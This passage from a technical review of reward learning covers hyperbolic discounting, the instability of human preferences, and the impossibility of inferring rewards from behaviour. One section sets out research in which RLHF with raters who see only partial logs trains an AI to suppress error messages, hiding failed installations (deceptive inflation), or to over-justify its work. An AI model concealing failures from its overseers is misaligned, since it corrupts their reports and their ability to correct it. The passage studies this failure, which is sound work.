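where k is how strongly the person discounts the future. This is hyperbolic discounting, and it makes people change their minds. With k = 1 and time in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only 55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day they take the $100 after all. A noise model would treat this reversal as a random slip, although it happens every time.

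People also differ in whether they foresee such reversals. A naive planner expects to stick to the plan, while a sophisticated planner predicts their own change of mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with simulated diners on a grid of streets, where the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop.

Suppose a donut gives a benefit of 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, while a meal at the cafe gives 3 on arrival and 7 one step later. The donut shop is three steps away, the cafe is five, and k is 1. From the start, the donut is worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.7 and the meal 3/6 + 7/7 = 1.5, so Alice, a naive planner, sets off for the cafe. But at the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the meal only 3/3 + 7/4 = 2.75, so she goes in. Beth has the same utilities but is a sophisticated planner. She knows that the short route would end with a donut, so she takes a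 seven-step detour to the cafe, which makes the meal worth 3/8 + 7/9 ≈ 1.15 from the start.

Alice's route therefore contains information that her destination does not. If she is a naive planner, she must value the cafe more than the donut shop, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. The other explanation is that she acts largely at random.

### Inferring utilities, beliefs and biases together

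The model represents a belief as a probability distribution over states of the world, such as a 90% chance that a noodle shop is open. The person updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each observation and averages utility over it to get expected utility. A false belief is a distribution that puts most of the probability on something untrue.

The researcher observes only the actions and has to infer everything else:

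P(U, b, k, Y, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, b, k, Y, β) · P(U, b, k, Y, β)

Here U stands for the utilities, b for the initial belief, and Y for the type of planner (naive, sophisticated or without discounting). The last factor is the prior, which Evans and colleagues made uniform within fixed limits for each quantity. They computed the joint posterior over a grid of possible values. It shows which explanations go together. For example, Alice's inferred utilities differ depending on whether she is naive or merely erratic.

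In the main example, a diner goes to the donut shop in two episodes and takes Beth's detour to the cafe in a third. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the diner prefers the cafe.

A model with noise alone gives the opposite result, because it explains choices only by how much the diner likes each place. Suppose the diner picks their favourite two-thirds of the time. The probability of two donuts and one meal is (2/3)² · (1/3), or 0.148, if the favourite is the donut shop, and 0.074 if it is the cafe. The donut shop is therefore twice as likely to be the favourite, and the third episode is treated as noise. The model can't explain the detour either, since a diner who simply preferred the cafe would take the shorter route.

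Temptation explains both the detour and the visits to the donut shop. Only someone who thinks the cafe is better overall has a reason to walk further to avoid the donut shop, and the same person may give in on other days. Even so, a probability of 0.59 is odds of only 1.4 to 1, partly because the model allows that the diner may be very erratic. The probability rises when Evans and colleagues make high noise less likely in the prior.

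The conclusion also depends on what counts as the preference. Evans and colleagues define it as utility without discounting, citing the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. For a diner who enjoys donuts and never regrets them, the choice made at the door might be a better guide to preference.

A false belief can also explain a detour that looks like temptation or noise. Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed and we don't know whether she knew. If she was confident it was open, the best explanation of her route is that she strongly likes noodles, found the door shut and settled for the cafe. If she knew it was closed, her liking for noodles can't explain the detour, which again points to temptation or noise. A second walk would help us tell these explanations apart, because Beth would have seen the closed door and noodles could no longer explain the same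 detour.

### Tests against human judges

Because people have long practice in guessing what others want, Evans and colleagues checked whether they draw similar conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two episodes in which either Alice or Beth seemed to like the cafe, and then saw the same diner's walk. The participants knew the diner had accurate information, and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding it scored highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety.

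In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier episodes and did not know what the diner believed. Thirty-one people wrote explanations for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, with the noodle shop now closed. For both walks, the model's three highest-scoring explanations were also the three most common among the judges. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which fits these walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

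The third experiment showed 50 people the three episodes with two donuts and one meal, and 54% concluded that the diner preferred the cafe, close to the model's 59%. But with 50 people the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. Still, it suggests that many people consider more than which place the diner chose most often.

These experiments show that people find the model's explanations plausible, but not that the explanations are correct. Evans and colleagues call for judging them by a standard other than human guesses. The model also allows for only a few kinds of planner, and without some restriction of this kind, behaviour cannot determine preferences.

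### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater's false beliefs can affect what an AI system learns to do, especially when the system works out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only a log or summary of the work. They assume that the rater works out what each log is worth on average, given what might have happened, and compares the averages:

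P(o over o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))), where V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

Here o is what the rater sees, s is a possible course of events, B(s | o) is how likely the rater thinks s is after seeing o, and G(s) is the true value of s to the rater. Ordinary RLHF ignores B and treats V as if it were G, so it trains the system to produce work that looks good to the rater.

In their example, an AI system installs a driver for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a program that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed installation subtracts 5. The system can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the system stopped there or hid a failure.

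Suppose the rater thinks both possibilities are equally likely. The rater then values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 and an openly reported failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the failure makes the work look better by 2 but actually makes it worse by 1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the open method is actually worth 3.5 on average and the concealing method 3, but the rater values them at 3.5 and 4.5.

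More generally, if the rater's suspicion is p and the extra cost of a hidden failure is h, the short log is worth 1 − p(5 + h). This exceeds −4 whenever

p < 5/(5 + h)

With h = 1, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who thinks there is an 80% chance that the system hid a failure will still reward hiding it.

Too much suspicion can instead lead training to favour a wasteful attempt. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the system should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But a rater with 90% suspicion values the resulting log at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, so training favours it because it shows that nothing was hidden.

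Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and neither requires the system to intend anything. They prove that when ordinary RLHF favours the wrong behaviour, at least one of the two occurs, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

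If the learned behaviour looks better to the rater than the best behaviour but is actually worse, the rater must be overestimating it more, or underestimating it less, than the best behaviour.

### What a correct model of beliefs repairs

If developers know B, they can fit G inside the formula above instead of fitting V. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Two of their four tests used the CUDA example. In the other two, the system installed Python and then the NumPy library. A successful NumPy installation produces no message unless the system turns on detailed logging, and the rater dislikes reading detailed logs.

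| Situation | Ordinary RLHF | With beliefs modelled | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success rate, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Open attempt |
| CUDA, 10% success rate, 90% suspicion | Open attempt | Stops after driver | Stops after driver |
| NumPy, rater 90% sure that silence means success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, rater 10% sure that silence means success | Installs with detailed log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

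Modelling the beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of four cases. But in the CUDA tests, the labels did not fully determine the values, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck.

A successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their values. Values of 11 for both cases fit the labels as well as values of 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off. A system trained on the second set of values would learn to suppress error messages, even though the model of the rater's beliefs is correct.

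In the NumPy example, the labels determine the values up to an irrelevant constant. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases a small error in B leads to only a small error in the values. Their bound on the error in the values is loose when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish between different sets of values.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody really holds a probability for every possible sequence of commands. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about a few features:

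rater's score = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

The true value is calculated the same way, but with the actual strengths instead of the believed ones. If researchers know what the rater believes about each item, they can write each score as a linear equation in the rater's values. Suppose a child gives a score of 1 to a story they believe has one unit of non-linear storytelling and one of moral lessons, and a score of 4 to a story they believe has three units and two. If x is the value the child places on non-linear storytelling and y the value they place on moral lessons, then x + y = 1 and 3x + 2y = 4. The solution is x = 2 and y = −1, so the child likes non-linear stories and dislikes moral lessons.

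In another example, a rater reviews computer programs and fails to notice a security hole in one of them. If the rater never notices a security hole in any program, the scores contain no information about how bad security holes are, and even a positive value for security holes fits the scores. Adding one program with a hole that the rater does notice solves the problem.

Suppose a rater gives −3 to a program with a security hole they noticed and 2 to a program with the same features, including a hole they missed. The rater must then value a security hole at −5, so the second program's correct score is also −3. This corrects the rater's score using the rater's own values. Researchers can make this correction only if they know that the second program has a hole and that the rater missed it, because the scores don't show either fact.

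In general, the true features of every possible output must be a weighted combination of the features the rater believes the reviewed items have. Prior knowledge about the rater's values can make up for missing items. For example, fewer stories are enough if we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons just as much.

Researchers don't need to know the exact features that the rater uses, because they can use a richer model that can express the same values and scores. However, more sets of values may then fit the scores. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

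### Answers without a preference behind them

The methods above assume that the rater has a preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues object that many answers don't reflect any existing preference. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. A constructed preference is a judgment the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One rater scored the same neutral chatbot reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

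Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled view. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the counts don't show how common it is. The classification depended partly on the content of the exchange. A changed score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition, because there is little in a greeting to have a preference about.

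More broadly, they found that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings on near-identical PRISM prompts (20%) differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those 136 pairs were for the same answer, and different answers can deserve different scores.

The evidence that wording affects ratings is stronger. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings each person gave to differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in about 71% of the 281 comparisons, but differed by more than 30 in 17%. One rater rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a rephrased version 0. These figures come from only three pairs of prompts, so they may not hold for other wordings.

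### Raters who judged the same items twice

When asked twice, people answer some questions more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two texts were, then judged the same texts again after a delay and in reversed order. Their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Judging similarity is more descriptive than stating a preference, which may be why the scores were so stable.

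People's moral choices are less stable in harder cases. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, 82 participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, but 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. At that rate, two answers from the same person to the same controversial case would differ about a fifth of the time. Wrong clicks are not the main reason, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

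Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and found that some people relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time. These people may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness but follow one that reflected a clearer preference. The researchers conclude that choices alone are not enough to identify the cause.

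They also trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. With a single model trained on everyone, the gap was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the answers vary.

Preferences between chatbot answers were even less stable in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten raters compared pairs of answers to their own questions, with one answer in each pair drawing on personal details about them. They repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

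Several explanations fit the 68% repeat rate. Suppose for simplicity that a rater who did not repeat a choice always switched to the other answer. Every rater might have a mild preference on every pair and follow it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or raters might have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and flip a coin on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Asking a third time would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. With four independent answers, the predictions differ, at 41% for mild preferences and 44% for coin flips, but measuring such a small difference reliably would take well over a thousand pairs.

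The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on which explanation is right. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices. If raters repeat such choices 74% of the time because they choose at random on some pairs, no model could predict more than about 74%, and this one is almost as good as possible. If they have a mild preference on every pair, a perfect model would reach about 85%.

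### What a rater model returns when nothing is stable

A rater model always returns an estimate, even for a rater with no preference. If a rater without an opinion picks answer A once, the plain Bradley-Terry model raises A's score as much as it would for a considered choice. Over many picks by raters without an opinion, the estimated gap between the two answers' scores is close to zero, as it also is for raters who have thought carefully and judge the answers equally good.

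Models with parameters for each rater hide a rater's lack of a settled preference. In the heterogeneous model, the rater's β falls towards zero, so the scores come from the other raters. With partial pooling, the model assigns the rater a preference close to the group's average. In the model by Evans and colleagues, if β is zero, all actions are equally likely whatever the utilities. The posterior over utilities therefore equals the prior, and any preference read from it is the researcher's initial assumption.

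When raters construct their preferences as they answer, the result depends on how researchers ask. Suppose a rater picks A 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another. A dataset that uses only the first wording shows a strong preference for A. An even mix of the two shows a tie, although the rater leans clearly one way under each wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model could handle all this. They accept that such models exist, but argue that the causes call for different remedies. In their view, developers should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where raters construct their preferences, and fix the task where raters misunderstand it. In their formal version, the hidden preference for a pair can be A, B or absent.

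A statistical model can include that third state, but researchers cannot tell from one label per pair when it applies. They need to vary the wording of questions, as well as repeat them and offer a no-preference option. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items to limit the cost. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting ratings on this basis would produce better reward models.

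## What happens when the model of the rater is wrong or cannot be checked

To correct a rater's choices, researchers need a rule that connects what the rater wants to what the rater does. Lang and colleagues could use the exact rule because they simulated the raters, and Evans and colleagues allowed for only a few kinds of planner. With real raters, researchers don't know the rule in advance and cannot infer it from the choices alone.

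### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule a planner. A planner is a function p that takes a reward R and returns behaviour p(R), the action the person takes in each possible situation. All of the person's biases, false beliefs and mistakes belong to p. Suppose we have watched someone long enough to predict their behaviour π perfectly. We then ask which pairs of planner and reward satisfy p(R) = π.

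For any reward R, there is a planner p that produces the person's policy π. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π. Watching the person for longer cannot rule out this pair of planner and reward, since we already know π and can predict everything they will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour. Applied to the rater who chose answer B to the pasta question, they are:

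- The planner ignores the reward and always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The rater clicked B without wanting anything.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The rater wanted to click B and never makes mistakes.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The rater is fully anti-rational and hates every choice they make.

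A fourth pair is harder to dismiss, because it keeps all the detail of a sensible explanation but reverses both the planner and the reward. Let (p, R) be the sensible pair, and let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour. It describes a rater who likes accurate answers and usually recognises them as one who likes inaccurate answers and usually fails to pick them. This extends the β = −1 reading to everything the person does.

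The mistake could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about unreliable reward signals to show that, whatever an AI system does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that contains a planner and a reward needs only a little extra code to compute the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A program that contains the behaviour also needs only a little extra code to produce any of the three degenerate pairs.

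Suppose the shortest program for the behaviour has 10,000 characters and each of these additions takes 50. Any pair that fits the behaviour then needs at least 9,950 characters, and the degenerate pairs need at most 10,050, so they are within 100 characters of the shortest possible explanation. The reversed pair differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish those two either.

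Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how much of each choice is bias. In one experiment, for example, people offered more or less money for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so the sensible pair contains information that the behaviour does not.

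The result depends on the programming language, because a language could use the single character "0" to stand for the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest. The shortest programs for the same pair in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. This restriction is reasonable, because someone designing a language with a short code for the sensible pair would already have to know which pair is sensible.

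Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above but allows mixtures that use one of these pairs in some situations and another in the rest.

### Normative assumptions

Researchers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions to choose between the pairs. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and researchers cannot get them from observation alone. Examples include excluding negative values of β and treating a liking for long answers as a bias.

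People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and they often agree. *Normative assumptions regret* notes that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias rather than a value. *Normative assumptions* suggests that these judgments come partly from feelings of regret, since someone who thinks "I should have done otherwise" is judging their own action to be a mistake.

One critic objected that simplicity might still favour a competent person with good aims over an "anti-competent" one with bad aims, if we consider the physical person and not just the pair (p, R). Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, replied that a preference is an interpretation people instinctively apply to one another, not a fact about the physical world, and that they tend to apply the same interpretation. If so, agreement between people shows that they share an assumption. That may be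 enough for a developer to build a system that understands people as they understand each other, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that nobody recognises.

The assumptions could also be fairly short. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that a rule for extracting someone's preferences can be much simpler than the preferences themselves. The rule "Ignore the choices that people regret once they know the facts" fits on one line, but applying it to a lifetime of choices could produce a very long list of preferences.

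Looking inside the decision process might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to stay in the hand. Either she wants his money and thinks her cards are better, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has concluded from his confident manner that he will win. These opposite rewards lead to the same action. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards alone, the first explanation would be more plausible, but we would still need to know which part of her brain represents the cards.

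### Learning biases from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not exclude the reversed pair, so they added known rewards in one method and a second assumption in the other. In the first method, the network learned how people plan from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, no rewards were known, so they assumed that people plan nearly optimally. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

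They tested both methods on simulated people moving around a grid in which some squares gave rewards or penalties. One person planned optimally, and the other five were naive about temptation, sophisticated about it, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Six more were noisy versions of the same people. The table gives the average percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

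| Assumption about the person | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (network) | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Noisy but unbiased (network) | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned from known rewards (network) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from optimal (network) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learned, with no starting assumption (network) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Near-optimal (exact planning) | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

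Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network that only approximates it. Their conclusion depends on the kind of error people make. It holds for people without noise, from whom exact planning recovered 96% of the reward while ignoring their biases. With noisy people, exact planning recovered only 48%, while the first learning method recovered 92%.

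The row with no starting assumption illustrates the impossibility result. The network in that row recovered almost none of the reward but predicted behaviour best. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started from optimal planning. Exact planning recovered 98% of the reward from the same person but predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. A rater model that predicts choices well may therefore still be wrong about what the rater wants.

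*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output approaches the average of the rewards that could have led to the behaviour, weighted by their probability. This is the best possible estimate, but if two opposite rewards lead to the same behaviour, it lies between them.

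On the grid tasks, this method came close to 100% for every kind of simulated person. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object to a goal after picking it up. The demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal, without any lifting. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the gestures made no progress.

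This required 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. In a test with other misleading demonstrations, the robot closed only 2% of the distance after training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. New behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the examples. A simulator provides true rewards with almost no effort, but for preference labels someone has to establish independently which answer is better in some pairs. Raters must then make the same kinds of error on those pairs as on the rest.

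### When the model is only slightly wrong

Every practical model of a rater is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. In the pasta example it does. The length bias of 1.5 turns a true gap of 1 into an apparent gap of −0.5, so a researcher who estimates the bias at 1.2 infers a gap of 0.7, and one who estimates it at 1.4 infers 0.9.

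Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward when people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any finite record of actions, they construct a person who differs from the model only at the recorded actions. These differences barely affect the overall distance between the two continuous distributions, but they make the inferred reward badly wrong because the likelihood depends only on the recorded actions.

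Real people are unlikely to be so awkward. Hong and colleagues show that the error stays under control if the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL

Here KL is the average distance between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions, and c measures the curvature of the log-probabilities. The assumption roughly means that improving the chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla switch to vanilla. The logistic curve satisfies the assumption if the score gaps are bounded.

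Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers inferred the pad's position from this behaviour, and their error fell steadily as they moved the model step by step from near-optimal players towards the real ones. However, their theorem, which shows that a better model helps, assumes that a correct model would determine the reward uniquely. This sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and the theorem does not address how researchers could recognise a better model.

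In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) look for the exact conditions under which a model tolerates errors. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' account, a model with softmax noise is guaranteed to find the best behaviour only if the real person takes the best action more often than any other. The pasta raters don't meet this condition, because 62% of them choose the worse answer.

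Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), has more pessimistic results. For a very wide class of models, arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour, the person's discounting of the future or the workings of the environment remove any guarantee. These results differ from those of Hong and colleagues partly because the latter exclude the worst cases by assumption. Hong and colleagues' result is the better guide to what usually happens, but Skalse and Abate's matters more if a rare failure would be very harmful.

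### Why known irrationality can be useful

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared correct and incorrect models of simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so a researcher might never discover that their theory of human bias was wrong. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better.

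A person with a known bias can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational rater always picks the better answer, whether the gap between the answers is 0.1 or 3. A noisy rater with β = 1 picks it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so enough repeated choices reveal the size of the gap.

Chan and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated driver who had one of four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to much the same manoeuvre, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward the driver had. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the behaviour gave as much information as narrowing the four possibilities to two. At that shorter range, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged normally.

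In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, each at its best setting, were more informative than rationality. But nobody can choose a rater's biases, and many other settings made inference worse. The benefit also requires knowing the bias quite precisely.

### A model of limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a bias that varies from one pair of answers to the next. Raters have limited time, and some differences are harder to notice than others. In Xing's model,

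log-odds of choosing i over j = η + β · (R_i − R_j)

The log-odds is the number inside the logistic function σ. R is the judgment the rater would reach after considering everything relevant. The attention β, which cannot be negative, is how strongly the true difference between the answers affects the rater's choice. η is the rater's default leaning towards one answer, for example because of its format. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair.

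An even split between two answers can therefore mean that they are equally good or that raters missed an important difference. In the second case, finding the better answer also takes many more labels. Even without a default, keeping the chance of error to at most 5% takes at least 3.24/(β · gap)² labels. For a gap of 1, that is 4 labels when β is 1 and 324 when β is 0.1.

Xing gives a test of whether any single set of scores can explain the choices. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are score differences, so around any loop of comparisons they must add up to zero:

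(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

If the sum differs from zero by more than sampling error can explain, no set of scores fits. A rater who pays equal attention to every pair passes this test when there is no default, because equal attention only rescales the scores. A rater with a constant liking for long answers also passes, because the fitted scores include that liking. The test can therefore detect uneven attention but not the length bias in the pasta example.

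Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C are written in the same style, so C's faults are easy to see next to B. A is written in a quite different style, and its advantages take effort to see.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Raters choosing the better answer |
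|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 rather than 0, so no set of scores fits exactly. With equally many labels for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that 47% of raters will prefer A to B, although 60% do.

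When log-odds are small, each answer's fitted score is proportional to the sum of its log-odds against the others. A's sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and B's is −0.4 + 2.0 = 1.6, so B scores higher than A because its easy win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. In this example, following the majority on each pair would give the right order.

A richer model does not solve the problem in general. Xing proves that for any choice probabilities between 0 and 1, any candidate rewards v and any attention β, the default

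η = observed log-odds − β · (v_i − v_j)

fits the data perfectly. The pasta labels, with log-odds of −0.5 for the accurate answer, fit a true gap of 1 with β = 1 and η = −1.5. They fit a gap of 5 with β = 0.1 and η = −1 just as well, and also a gap of −0.5 with β = 1 and no default. Here attention and defaults play the part of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner.

If we assume that there are no defaults, the labels determine which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. However, that assumption rules out the length bias from the start.

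### Votes, response times and gaze

Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could represent was 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Sampling error alone would produce a share of about 2.5% on average, and would produce one this large less than 1% of the time.

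A single score for each model is therefore not quite right, but the best scores lose only about 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that loss is sampling error. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Uneven attention is only one possible cause, because different people voted on different questions, and mixing their preferences can create the same pattern.

To get direct evidence on attention, Xing used an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. One step of difference changed the log-odds of the choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference.

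Response time provided 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. This resembles a default, though people may also look longer at the bar they are already about to choose.

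Xing recommends recording response times for preference labels too, to help distinguish pairs of equally good answers from pairs whose differences raters missed. This may work when raters notice that a comparison is difficult. But in the pasta example, a rater who never reaches the false sentence about salt may choose B quickly and confidently. The short response time would then suggest a large difference in favour of the wrong answer.

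### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

If several rewards remain possible, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend the decision whose worst loss across those rewards is smallest, rather than one based on an arbitrarily chosen reward. They also report the size of that loss, which shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

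Suppose only two explanations remain for the pasta labels: a gap of 1 with a length bias, and a gap of −0.5 without one. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.25, which matches neither explanation but is off by 0.75 in either case. Choosing one of the explanations risks an error of 1.5. If the remaining gaps were 1 and −1, as with a sensible pair and its reversal, the safest estimate would be 0, and the labels would have contributed nothing. Reducing the worst-case error would require information that rules out one explanation.

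## Why a bias shared by all raters cannot be seen in their ratings

Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows a person's planner to be any function, but the problem also arises in BARP, a more restricted model in which each rater adds a bonus to items of a certain kind, such as long answers. The ratings don't determine the size of the average bonus, whether raters compare answers or score them.

### The same ratings with a different bonus

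Let rater j value item k at

θ_k + b_j · x_k

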